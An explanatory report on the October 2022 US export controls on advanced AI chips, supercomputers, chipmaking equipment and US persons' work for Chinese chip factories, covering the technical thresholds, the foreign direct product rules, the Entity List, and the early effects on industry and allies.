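# The October 7, 2022 US export rule on advanced chips and chipmaking for China

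## Why the United States wrote the rule

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted China's access to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), parts for supercomputers, the machines that make advanced chips, and help from Americans in making such chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, issued the restrictions as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comments are collected. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, the equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on Americans on October 12, and the chip and supercomputer controls on October 21. Companies could still apply for permission to sell, but for most sales BIS would presume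 that it should refuse.

### How US export controls work

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and uses. They do not restrict most trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that only a small percentage of US technology exports to China is controlled.

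When the EAR require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. The requirement can mean anything from paperwork to something very close to a ban, depending largely on the review policy attached to it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

BIS can tie a licence requirement to an item, a use or a buyer. It keeps a control list of items, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN); the 2022 rule created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. The list began as a warning about buyers who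 might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The government later widened the grounds for listing to any activity against US national security or foreign policy.

Without the foreign direct product rule, the controls would matter little to a Chinese company that bought its chips from a factory outside the United States. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the EAR cover some goods made entirely abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of equipment that itself came from such technology. According to Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), a chip falls under US jurisdiction if the factory uses US-made machines for even part of the work, so the rule would cover an AI chip that a Shanghai firm designs and has made in Taiwan. Gregory Allen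 of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that no advanced chip factory in the world can do without US technology.

### Why the links between chips matter

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built them to draw images, but they also turned out to suit deep learning, the method behind the current AI boom. Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. A single chip doesn't have enough memory for this. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and training needs more memory for working data. The largest version of the A100, the AI chip that the US company Nvidia introduced in 2020, holds 80 gigabytes.

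Developers therefore split the work over hundreds or thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange partial results continually, and a chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting for the others, however fast it calculates. This is why the rule's criteria covered a chip's connections as well as its speed. In the CSIS paper, Allen interprets the rule as an attempt by the White House to catch chips meant for the data centres and supercomputers that train and run large models, while leaving China free to buy powerful chips that work alone, such as those in video game consoles.

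### Blocking named users, and why it failed

Before 2022, US officials had tried to keep the United States about two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. They had also blocked sales to particular Chinese buyers with military ties, such as the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military institution in Changsha that builds supercomputers.

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. According to the bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which the US government believed were in use for "nuclear explosive activities". The Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China* noted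 that Tianhe-2 was then the world's fastest computer and ran on two kinds of Intel chip. The listing therefore became known as a ban on Intel chips, although BIS did not name Intel and promised to review licence applications for the four Chinese institutions case by case. Seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, listed in the same notice for supporting terrorist groups, faced a presumption of denial.

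The listing ended direct sales but not the supply. According to Allen's account for CSIS, shell companies kept buying for the Chinese military, and NUDT built new world-leading supercomputers with the same Intel Xeon processors it was no longer supposed to get. BIS's records support at least the part about disguise. When BIS revised NUDT's entry in 2019, it added four aliases that the university had used since the original listing, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. BIS had anticipated this in 2015, when it gave no advance notice partly because buyers who saw a listing coming might set up new aliases or change addresses.

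Even a well-kept list of barred users can fail to keep goods from them. The EAR forbid a company to supply a barred user *knowingly*, and a seller may not know who is behind an unfamiliar trading firm. US officials thought China's strategy of "military-civil fusion" made this problem worse. Under that strategy, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers separating civilian research and commerce from the armed forces and arms industry, so even an honest seller dealing with a real commercial customer could be supplying the military indirectly. In the text of the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited this as one reason its existing limits on Americans' activities had become less effective, because they generally applied only when a person knew of the forbidden use, and fusion made that use harder to know about.

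CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that procurement records show the Chinese government and military had for years openly sought US chips to run AI surveillance systems and military supercomputers.

The administration therefore decided to stop sorting Chinese buyers into military and civilian ones. For top-end AI chips, the licence requirement would cover the whole country, including, as Allen points out, an American company that runs a data centre there. Officials would no longer need to identify the end user inside China, but the rule would also catch a great many buyers with no military connection. Shell companies could still buy chips abroad and smuggle them into China.

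### Sullivan's case for the largest possible lead

Besides keeping chips from China's military, the United States aimed to keep China as far behind as possible in technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out this second aim publicly three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the text of his September 16 speech to a technology summit in Washington, he suggested that perhaps 80 percent of success would depend on 20 percent of technologies. He named three families of technology as the most important: computing (including chips and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. He called these "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up progress in many other fields, including military ones.

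He then said that US export controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He argued that this approach no longer suited the times, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips (which calculate) and memory chips (which store data).

Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy rises as China's own industry improves, so the gap stays roughly the same. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, the limit can stay where it is even when China catches up with it, while the best chips elsewhere get better every year. Allen reported in the CSIS paper that the administration intended to keep its chip thresholds fixed in this way.

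If chips speed up everything else, a lead in chips is worth more than a lead in most things, and Sullivan was right that there was no special reason to prefer a fixed gap. But this alone does not show that the lead should be "as large as possible". That also depends on how many sales US firms would lose and how much a wider lead would push China to build its own industry, and Sullivan did not go into either. He instead described a rival "determined to overtake" the United States and ready to spend almost without limit. In an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, written after he left office, Sullivan said American policy had assumed for decades that China was "just a few steps behind" in the same race and that the US lead would last, perhaps without any effort to sustain it.

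In the September speech, Sullivan also described a less defensive use for export controls. He pointed to the technology restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine and said that controls could go beyond prevention to harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces.

Five days after the rule came out, Sullivan described it in much more modest terms. In a second set of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), given at Georgetown University on October 12 to launch the National Security Strategy, he called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and an example of "small yard, high fence". He said that think tanks, universities and conferences had used the phrase for years, and that the administration was now putting it into practice.

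The "high fence" is a promise to strictly control whatever lies inside the yard, so that rivals cannot use American and allied technology against American and allied security. Sullivan placed "chokepoints for foundational technologies" inside the yard. The "small yard" is a promise to keep the protected set narrow. In The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz writes that this was supposed to mean controlling a few advanced technologies with military applications while wider trade and investment with China continued. He thought the two goals were "inherently in conflict", since the administration wanted a fundamental shift in the technology contest without upsetting the world economy.

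A technology that multiplies power across many fields also has many civilian uses for the same reason. The stronger Sullivan's September argument is, the harder it becomes to limit controls to a small set of technologies. Observers disagreed from the start about whether the 2022 rule was that narrow.

### The reasons in the rule itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to give its own reasons in the rule's preamble, the explanation before the legal text, and they are narrower than Sullivan's. BIS said China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other advanced missiles. It said China was also using them to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for jobs such as radar and jamming. Outside the military, BIS said, AI surveillance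 tools were monitoring and tracking citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

BIS also quoted the 2021 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, who expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Modelling a nuclear explosion takes an enormous amount of calculation, and BIS argued that faster, more efficient chips would help.

This list does not include a general lead in AI. BIS mentioned that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it stated its purpose as limiting Chinese AI and supercomputing "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". BIS went further in the part on chipmaking equipment, where it wrote that China's ability to make these advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to US interests, which is much closer to Sullivan's position.

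The difference probably comes partly from the kind of document each was. A speech can set any goal, whereas BIS was acting under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and tied its new limits on Americans' activities to the weapons programmes that the Act mentions. The difference still matters for judging the rule, which could do well by one aim and badly by the other. Slowing warhead and missile design depends on whether the Chinese military can get enough chips, and a weapons laboratory may not need very many. Success in gaining the largest possible lead in AI would be measured by how far Chinese developers as a whole fall behind. In the CSIS paper, Allen took the broad view, treating the rule as a sign that the administration believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI".

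### The August letters

The US government imposed the first restrictions privately, six weeks before the rule. On August 26, 2022, it sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that certain exports now need a licence, without any published rule. The public learned of the letter on August 31, when Nvidia reported it to the US financial regulator.

Mejia (2022), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, reproduces the key passage of Nvidia's filing. The license requirement took effect immediately and covered exports to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia, where Nvidia said it sold nothing. It applied to the A100, its forthcoming successor, the H100, and any system containing either chip. It also applied to any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip link speed both roughly matched or exceeded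 the A100's. The government's stated reason was the risk of military use or diversion to military users.

Two days before the letter, Nvidia had given investors a forecast for its next quarter. The forecast included about $400 million in sales to Chinese customers that the letter put in doubt, finanzen.at (2022) reported. Nvidia could lose up to that amount, but only if the customers turned down its other products or the government refused licences. The company also warned that the letter could delay its work on the H100 and force it to move some operations out of China.

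Nvidia's American competitor AMD received similar orders. According to McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, AMD had to stop sending its top AI chip, the MI250, to China but could keep selling the older MI100, and it expected no material effect on its business. The Commerce Department made no formal announcement, but a spokesperson linked the policy to military-civil fusion and said more measures might follow.

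Critics of the letters argued that Chinese chip designers had needed customers to catch up with Nvidia but couldn't win them with inferior chips, and that Washington had now given them those customers. Allen, in the CSIS paper, accepted the reasoning but said it showed only how incomplete the policy was in September. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so neither letter stopped a Chinese firm from designing a rival to the A100 and having it made in Taiwan. The October rule applied the performance tests to every seller, used the foreign direct product rule to block access to factories abroad, and restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips at home.

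## Which chips the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used numerical criteria to define which chips the rule covered. It did not list products or define AI. When exporters asked what BIS meant by AI, Kendler, the BIS official who signed the rule, replied in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters.

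The parameters are in ECCN 3A090. A chip falls under this entry only if it meets both of these tests:

1. **Transfer rate.** The chip has, or is "programmable to have", a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The total covers both directions and all the chip's inputs and outputs, except those to volatile memory.
2. **Performance.** The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of those operations, comes to 4,800 or more.

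Volatile memory is working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Almost every GPU has a very fast connection to its own memory, so counting that connection would bring ordinary graphics cards under the rule. Because the rule excludes it, the first test mostly measures how fast a chip can exchange data with other processors.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works with. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can often do 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases, and BIS uses these figures as its example. The multiplication stops a chip from scoring higher just because its maker quotes speeds for shorter numbers.

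BIS also required exporters to use the highest figures that the maker claims in a manual or brochure, with every part of the chip working at once. Real programs run slower, but anyone can check a brochure without testing a chip. If a chip handled several bit lengths, BIS counted the one with the highest product. The A100, for example, would fall below the threshold if judged on 64-bit arithmetic, where it scores only 1,248.

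BIS also excludes speed gains from "sparsity", a shortcut that lets some Nvidia chips skip part of the work when many of a model's numbers are zero. Nvidia advertises twice the speed with this shortcut, but BIS counts only the "dense" speed without it. The words "programmable to have" cover a chip that ships with slow links but could later be reprogrammed to run them at 600 GB/s.

BIS tried to cover unusual designs too, so the entry includes chips that calculate with analog signals or light, and units that work like artificial neurons. Exporters multiply an analog unit's speed by 8, as if the unit worked on 8-bit numbers. If a chip combines several kinds of unit, exporters add up their scores.

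### The sums for four Nvidia chips

BIS appears to have based both limits on the A100, which the government had already used as the benchmark in its August letter to Nvidia. NVIDIA (2021) rates the A100 at 312 TOPS on dense 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying this by the bit length gives 4,992, only 4 percent over the performance limit, and the 8-bit speed of 624 TOPS gives the same result. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, carries 600 GB/s, which is exactly the transfer limit. PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the computer, adds another 64 GB/s.

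The newer H100 is far over both limits. NVIDIA (2022) estimated about 1,000 TOPS on dense 16-bit arithmetic when it announced the chip. A later NVIDIA datasheet lists 1,979 with sparsity for the SXM version, which is built for large servers, so the dense speed is half that, about 989. Lockwood, an online reference on GPU hardware, lists 989.4. Multiplying that by 16 gives about 15,830, more than three times the limit. NVLink on this version carries 900 GB/s.

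The A100's predecessor, the V100, falls below both thresholds. NVIDIA (2019) lists the version with the faster link at 300 GB/s and 125 TOPS, which multiplied by 16 bits gives 2,000.

The rule did not cover the RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in autumn 2022, because its connection to other chips was too slow. Nvidia rates the card at 660.6 TOPS on dense 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that by the bit length gives about 5,285, more than the A100. But the card has no NVLink, and its PCIe connection carries 64 GB/s, about a tenth of the rule's 600 GB/s threshold. Its connection to its own memory runs at 1,008 GB/s, which would have met the threshold if BIS had counted it.

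| Chip | Dense TOPS at 16 bits | TOPS × bit length | Fastest link (GB/s) | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (SXM2) | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 (SXM) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| H100 (SXM) | about 989 | about 15,830 | 900 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | about 5,285 | 64 | No |

### What the "and" did

The RTX 4090 shows why the drafters wanted a transfer test. With the performance test alone, BIS would have banned sales of a gaming card to Chinese consumers. The transfer test alone would have covered network switches, which move a great deal of data but are not AI processors. Each switch chip that Nvidia announced with the H100 handles 13.6 terabits per second, or 1,700 GB/s. Kendler said BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to disturb commercial trade as little as possible.

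The drawback was that a designer who wanted to sell in China needed a chip that failed only one test. A chip with a total transfer rate of 599 GB/s was outside 3A090 however fast it could calculate. An A100 would have needed its NVLink cut to below 536 GB/s, since its 64 GB/s of PCIe also counted towards the total. The designer could instead keep the fast links and hold the chip's performance under 4,800, but nearly every customer would notice a slower processor, while a customer who uses one chip at a time loses little from slower links. Nvidia cut the links in the A800 and H800, and BIS dropped the transfer test a year later.

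Chips below the limits still faced some controls. BIS added a lower tier to an existing entry, 3A991, for chips with at least 8 TOPS or at least 150 GB/s of transfer. Both the V100 and the RTX 4090 are well above that. An exporter needed no licence to send such a chip to an ordinary Chinese buyer, but did need one for Iran, Syria or North Korea. The lower tier also mattered for Chinese supercomputers.

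### Servers, licences and the starting date

BIS created a second entry, ECCN 4A090, for computers, circuit boards and other components that contain at least one chip over the 3A090 limits. Without it, a company could have avoided the rule by exporting the chips inside a server. BIS applied the same limits to chips classified elsewhere on the control list, for instance as encryption products, so exporters couldn't avoid them by classifying a chip differently.

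From October 21, 2022, anyone sending these chips or computers to China, including Hong Kong, needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. In the CSIS paper, Allen called this requirement a ban in practice. BIS still expected the controls on advanced chips and computers to bring in 1,600 more licence applications a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's statements differ on how it would treat license applications from American and allied companies with sites in China. Under the rule, the bureau would review these applications case by case if they concerned chipmaking items. The rule has no such exception for AI chips, but Kendler told exporters that case-by-case review for these companies applied to all the new controls.

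The date mattered most to companies that built servers. Kendler confirmed that server makers without an August letter could ship to China without a licence until October 21. After that, owners of equipment that had reached China lawfully could still get repairs and software updates.

Many companies send chips to China for assembly or testing and then sell them elsewhere. BIS let companies not headquartered in China or certain other countries keep doing this with controlled chips until April 7, 2023, provided that the final customer was outside China.

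### How the rule reached a Chinese chip made in Taiwan

Suppose that a company in Shanghai designs a chip to match the A100 and hires a factory in Taiwan to make it. The chip never passes through the United States, and neither company is American. Under the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, the chip still comes under the EAR if three things are true:

1. The chip meets both 3A090 tests.
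2. It is the direct product of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR. Alternatively, the factory, or a "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software.
3. The seller knows that the chip is going to China, either alone or inside most kinds of electronic product.

The Taiwanese factory would then need a US licence to send the finished chips to Shanghai.

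The second condition is easy to meet, as Allen explains in the CSIS paper. Chip designers depend on specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and the three leading suppliers are all headquartered in the United States. Even if the Shanghai company found another program, the factory would still use American machines. Using a pirated copy, or one bought before the ban, would not help either.

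BIS also added a control at an earlier stage, when the Shanghai company sends its design to Taiwan. A company headquartered in China needs a US licence to send the production files for a 3A090-level chip from China to any other country if it developed those files with software subject to the EAR. This applies even if the company plans to sell every chip outside China. BIS justified the requirement by pointing to Chinese-designed chips that had been diverted to China's military modernisation.

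US officials can hardly inspect files that one Asian company sends to another, so in practice this control depends on the factory. A general prohibition in the EAR forbids anyone to do anything further with technology exported without a required licence, so a Taiwanese factory that made chips from unlicensed files would itself break US rules. BIS advised recipients to confirm that the sender had a licence. Few factories would take such an order for the sake of one customer because, according to Allen, they would risk losing their own access to American equipment.

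Like Nvidia, the Shanghai company could legally redesign its chip so that it no longer met both of the rule's tests. It could then still have the chip made in Taiwan, as long as the company wasn't on the Entity List and the chip wasn't meant for a supercomputer.

### Supercomputers built from permitted chips

The 3A090 limits apply to each chip separately. A Chinese buyer could still combine thousands of permitted chips into a very powerful machine, and BIS wrote a separate rule for that.

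BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The space can include the floor between racks. The space limit excludes systems that spread the same computing power over a much larger site.

Chips outside 3A090 can reach these figures in large enough numbers. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, does 82.6 trillion calculations per second on 32-bit numbers, so about 2,420 of them would reach 200 petaflops, or about six for each of the 400 racks. The V100 does 7.8 trillion per second on 64-bit numbers, so about 12,800 would reach 100 petaflops.

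The rule's limit is 100 petaflops, a tenth of the 1,000 petaflops an exascale machine does, though Kendler described the machines in question as "exascale supercomputers". The definition applies regardless of a machine's purpose, so a commercial company's cluster for training AI models could count as a supercomputer just as a weapons laboratory's could.

Exporters needed a licence to supply a wide range of chips and computers, including those in the lower 3A991 tier, for building, running or repairing such a supercomputer in China. A second foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to parts made abroad with US technology. BIS would again review applications with a presumption of denial, and it allowed no licence exceptions, even for replacement parts.

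All this applied only if the seller knew where the goods were going. BIS no longer relied on sellers' knowledge of their customers for the most powerful chips, but it still did for less powerful ones. A distributor that sold RTX 4090s in small lots to trading firms might never learn that they had ended up in the same machine. Even an honest supplier might know a system's speed but not its size, and Kendler suggested that companies in that position ask BIS for guidance. BIS expected the supercomputer rule to bring only five more licence applications a year.

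### The 28 listed organisations

For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS restricted chips regardless of performance. They include seven national supercomputing centres and four universities, among them the National University of Defense Technology. They also include chip designers such as Phytium and Hygon, and companies known for facial or speech recognition, such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

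Sellers already needed a licence to supply these organisations with anything subject to the EAR, but many chips made outside the United States were not subject to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with a third foreign direct product rule, marked on the Entity List as "footnote 4". A foreign-made item now came under the EAR if it was the direct product of certain US technology or software, or was made in a factory that was itself such a product, and if the seller knew that one of the 28 was involved. An organisation counted as involved if it was the buyer, a go-between or the final user, or if the item would go into equipment it had made or ordered.

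BIS explained that ordinary export controls would not stop many supercomputer parts based on US technology because they are made outside the United States. It would apply a presumption of denial to almost all license applications. For five of the AI companies, BIS kept case-by-case review for a few items, including those needed to detect or treat infectious disease.

In the CSIS paper, Allen compared the measure to earlier US restrictions on Huawei, which had forced Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years. He thought the aim was to put the 28 listed organisations out of business. Chinese chip designers faced this measure only if BIS had listed them. Allen was surprised that the list left out Cambricon, a capable designer of AI chips, because its customers included blacklisted companies that supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military. In October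 2022, Cambricon could still order chips below the 3A090 limits from a factory in Taiwan, provided they weren't for a supercomputer or one of the 28, while Phytium, which was listed, needed a licence for even the simplest chip from the same factory.

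## The rules on chip factories, equipment and US persons, and the first assessments

The limits on AI chips stopped Chinese companies from having their best designs made in Taiwan, but the companies could still try to make those chips in China. BIS tried to prevent this with three controls on Chinese chip factories. It added certain machines to its export control list, required a licence for anything subject to US export rules that was going to an advanced factory, and restricted what Americans could do there even when the goods were entirely foreign.

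### Eleven deposition tools

The eleven entries in the first layer, ECCN 3B090, all describe deposition tools, which coat a silicon wafer with very thin films. Most of the films are metals such as cobalt and tungsten, which form the contacts and the lowest wires carrying current to the transistors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a later revision of the equipment rules, these wires limit transistor performance as chips shrink. One of the 2022 entries covers tools that fill a gap with metal from the bottom up and leave no hole larger than 3 nanometres.

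Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, explained the choice of tools in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He said that only American companies made "the 11 or so tools", so no foreign rival could immediately take over the sales.

At least one company disagreed, telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the tungsten entry covered tools that foreign firms also sold, and that chipmakers had used such tools for more than two decades to make much older kinds of chip. In the 2023 revision, BIS accepted that the words "capable of" could cover equipment for older chips, and instead described what a tool does or is designed to do. It also moved the entries into the older ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002, and added many other machines for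 etching, cleaning and patterning wafers.

### Any item for an advanced factory

The second layer, section 744.23 of the EAR, has no list of goods. It required a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help develop or produce chips at a factory in China that made any of these:

- **Logic chips** with non-planar transistors, or at the 16/14-nanometre node or below. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, which gives better control of the current.
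- **NAND memory**, the kind that stores data in phones and solid-state drives, with 128 layers or more of memory cells.
- **DRAM**, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip.

A seller who didn't know what a Chinese chip factory made still needed a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology, so sellers gained much less by not asking.

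The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted on October 28, treats each building as a separate factory. If one building has both 14-nanometre and 28-nanometre lines, the rule covers the whole building. If the 28-nanometre line is in the building next door, a supplier can serve it without a licence under this provision, but must take care that the goods stay there. The guidance excludes plants that only assemble, test or package finished chips.

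Section 744.23 also covered anything under US export controls that would help a company in China develop or produce chipmaking tools, even fairly basic ones, or their parts. This affected Western toolmakers too, because some of them bought parts from Chinese suppliers. In 2023, BIS gave toolmakers from the United States and allied countries a temporary licence to continue some of this trade until the end of 2025, giving them time to find suppliers elsewhere.

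The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would by default refuse license applications for Chinese-owned factories. It would review applications case by case for factories owned by American companies or by companies from listed allied or partner countries, such as South Korea or Taiwan. BIS expected 50 extra applications a year for the listed tools and 25 for the factory and toolmaking provisions of section 744.23.

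### Americans as the controlled item

A machine made in Europe or Japan with few American parts can fall outside the EAR, and section 744.23 then doesn't apply to it. The third layer, section 744.6(c)(2), therefore restricts what US persons can do. From October 12, they needed a licence to ship an item outside the EAR to an advanced Chinese factory, to help someone else ship it, or to service it there. A US person is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States.

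The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control Americans' support for nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and a few other activities, but not their work for foreign chipmakers in general. BIS may also "inform" US persons that a particular activity could amount to such support and so needs a licence, and it used the October rule to inform all US persons at once. Its reasons, given in the preamble, were that faster chips help weapons designers and that military-civil fusion hides who uses the chips. A person could therefore need a licence without knowing of any link to a weapon.

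This is a long chain of reasoning, and it would apply to almost any technology that speeds up calculation. One commenter pointed out to BIS that US allies had similar powers over their citizens' support for weapons programmes, but that none had told its citizens that work on advanced chips in China could count as such support.

The word "facilitating" caused the most alarm, because it could include a lawyer or a shipping clerk. "I was not trying to go after the billing clerk," Estevez said at the CNAS event. The October 28 guidance narrowed the restriction to people who authorise a shipment, deliver the goods or service them. It exempted administrative and clerical work, carrying out someone else's decision, and development or production work not directly tied to supplying or servicing particular items, unless the person knew of a violation. The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *BIS Publishes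 FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) describes the exempt clerical work as support for a project that "a non-US person" had already approved.

### An engineer at a European toolmaker

Suppose an American engineer lives in the Netherlands and works for a Dutch toolmaker. In November 2022, her manager asks her to repair one of the company's machines at a Chinese-owned factory that makes 14-nanometre logic chips. The machine has so few American parts that the EAR don't cover it.

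A US citizen who repairs chipmaking machines at a Chinese factory is a US person wherever she lives and whoever pays her. If the factory meets the logic threshold, she needs a licence, because repair counts as servicing, and BIS would probably refuse it. She needs one even if she works only on the factory's 28-nanometre line, if that line is in the same building. She also needs one if she doesn't know what the factory makes, because chipmaking machines fall under the provision for uncertain cases. If the machine matches the description in 3B090, she needs a licence whatever the factory makes.

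Her Dutch colleague can do the same repair without a licence if he brings no parts or technology subject to the EAR. She can book his flight but can't authorise a shipment of spare parts for him.

So a Chinese factory could lose a particular engineer because of the control and still get the repair. The control mattered most where Americans had skills that their employers couldn't quickly replace. It also gave foreign companies a reason not to hire Americans, a problem the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the 2023 revision. From November 17, 2023, the bureau exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or in listed allied and partner countries, unless a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo held a majority stake in the employer. Our engineer could then make the repair without a US-person licence, and the Dutch government would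 decide whether her employer could serve the factory. She would still need a licence if she worked for the Chinese factory itself.

### The first months

On October 12, five days after the rule was issued, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice. ASML is the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. American toolmakers also withdrew staff from Chinese factories. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that personnel in China were "in immediate danger of violating the controls".

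No reliable count exists of how many people left. When a reporter asked Estevez whether it was dozens or hundreds, he said he didn't know. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, which gives some idea of how many people had to decide whether to leave. The guidance on clerical work came 16 days after the restriction took effect. *Just the Facts*, a note from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, said it "would have been a nice thing to know" earlier.

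The three largest American toolmakers warned investors of heavy losses:

| Company | Expected loss of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $250 million to $550 million | Quarter ending October 2022 |
| Lam Research | $2 billion to $2.5 billion | 2023 |
| KLA | $600 million to $900 million | 2023 |

These forecasts covered lost sales to restricted factories. Other Chinese customers more than made up for those losses for the industry as a whole. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. Much of this went to factories making older chips, which the rule allowed, and some was stockpiling.

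BIS treated foreign-owned factories much more leniently. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, which make much of their memory in China, and TSMC of Taiwan received one-year authorisations to keep supplying their plants there. The October guidance confirmed only that BIS had issued authorisations "in limited circumstance". BIS later gave the two Korean companies open-ended permission, withdrew it with effect from the end of 2025, and then approved their equipment supplies for 2026 only. The temporary general licence for assembly and testing, which ran until April 7, 2023, did not help chip factories.

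China's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises", and on December 12, 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle national security issues. A Chinese victory would have had little effect, because the WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019, so a losing government could block a ruling by appealing.

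### Bringing in Japan and the Netherlands

The United States acted without public commitments from the other two leading countries in chipmaking equipment. Estevez called the rule a "down payment" to show allies that American companies would bear costs too, and he expected a deal soon.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment controls in late January 2023. The Dutch government announced in March that it would control advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines, and its licence requirement began on September 1. Japan announced controls on 23 kinds of equipment, which took effect on July 23. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China as the target.

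Chinese factories thus had nine to eleven months after the American rule to buy from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. The Dutch limit also left out some older machines that could still help make advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over these machines if they were going to advanced factories and contained any American parts, but it promised not to use this authority if the exporting country put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands took over licensing of these machines in September 2024.

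### Four chokepoints

Gregory Allen's CSIS paper was the most influential early defence of the rule. He described four "chokepoints" where American companies dominated: AI chips, chip-design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components inside that equipment. In his account, each control blocked a way around the one before it. If Chinese companies couldn't buy Nvidia's chips, they would design their own and have them made in Taiwan. If they lost access to Taiwan, they could use pirated design software and make the chips in China on older machines. If they couldn't buy more machines, they would try to build them, for which they would want American components.

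This is a good argument for having all four controls, but it also means a leak in one weakens the others. Allen called the rule "fundamentally unilateral" and said getting allies to join would be a major challenge.

Other writers thought this problem was more serious than he did. *The Illusion of Controls*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article republished in part by CNAS, argued that countries "cannot easily weaponize interdependence", especially in supply chains. It disputed the popular comparison with the dollar, which the United States has used to shut governments out of the global financial system. Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, written shortly before the rule, had listed untested assumptions behind the policy, including that foreign firms wouldn't gradually remove American parts from their products and that China would struggle to innovate around the controls.

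Many companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in their comments that foreign firms would "design out" American products, so the United States would lose both sales and control over the technology. BIS replied that it had refined the rules partly to avoid this, and that it expected other countries to adopt the controls.

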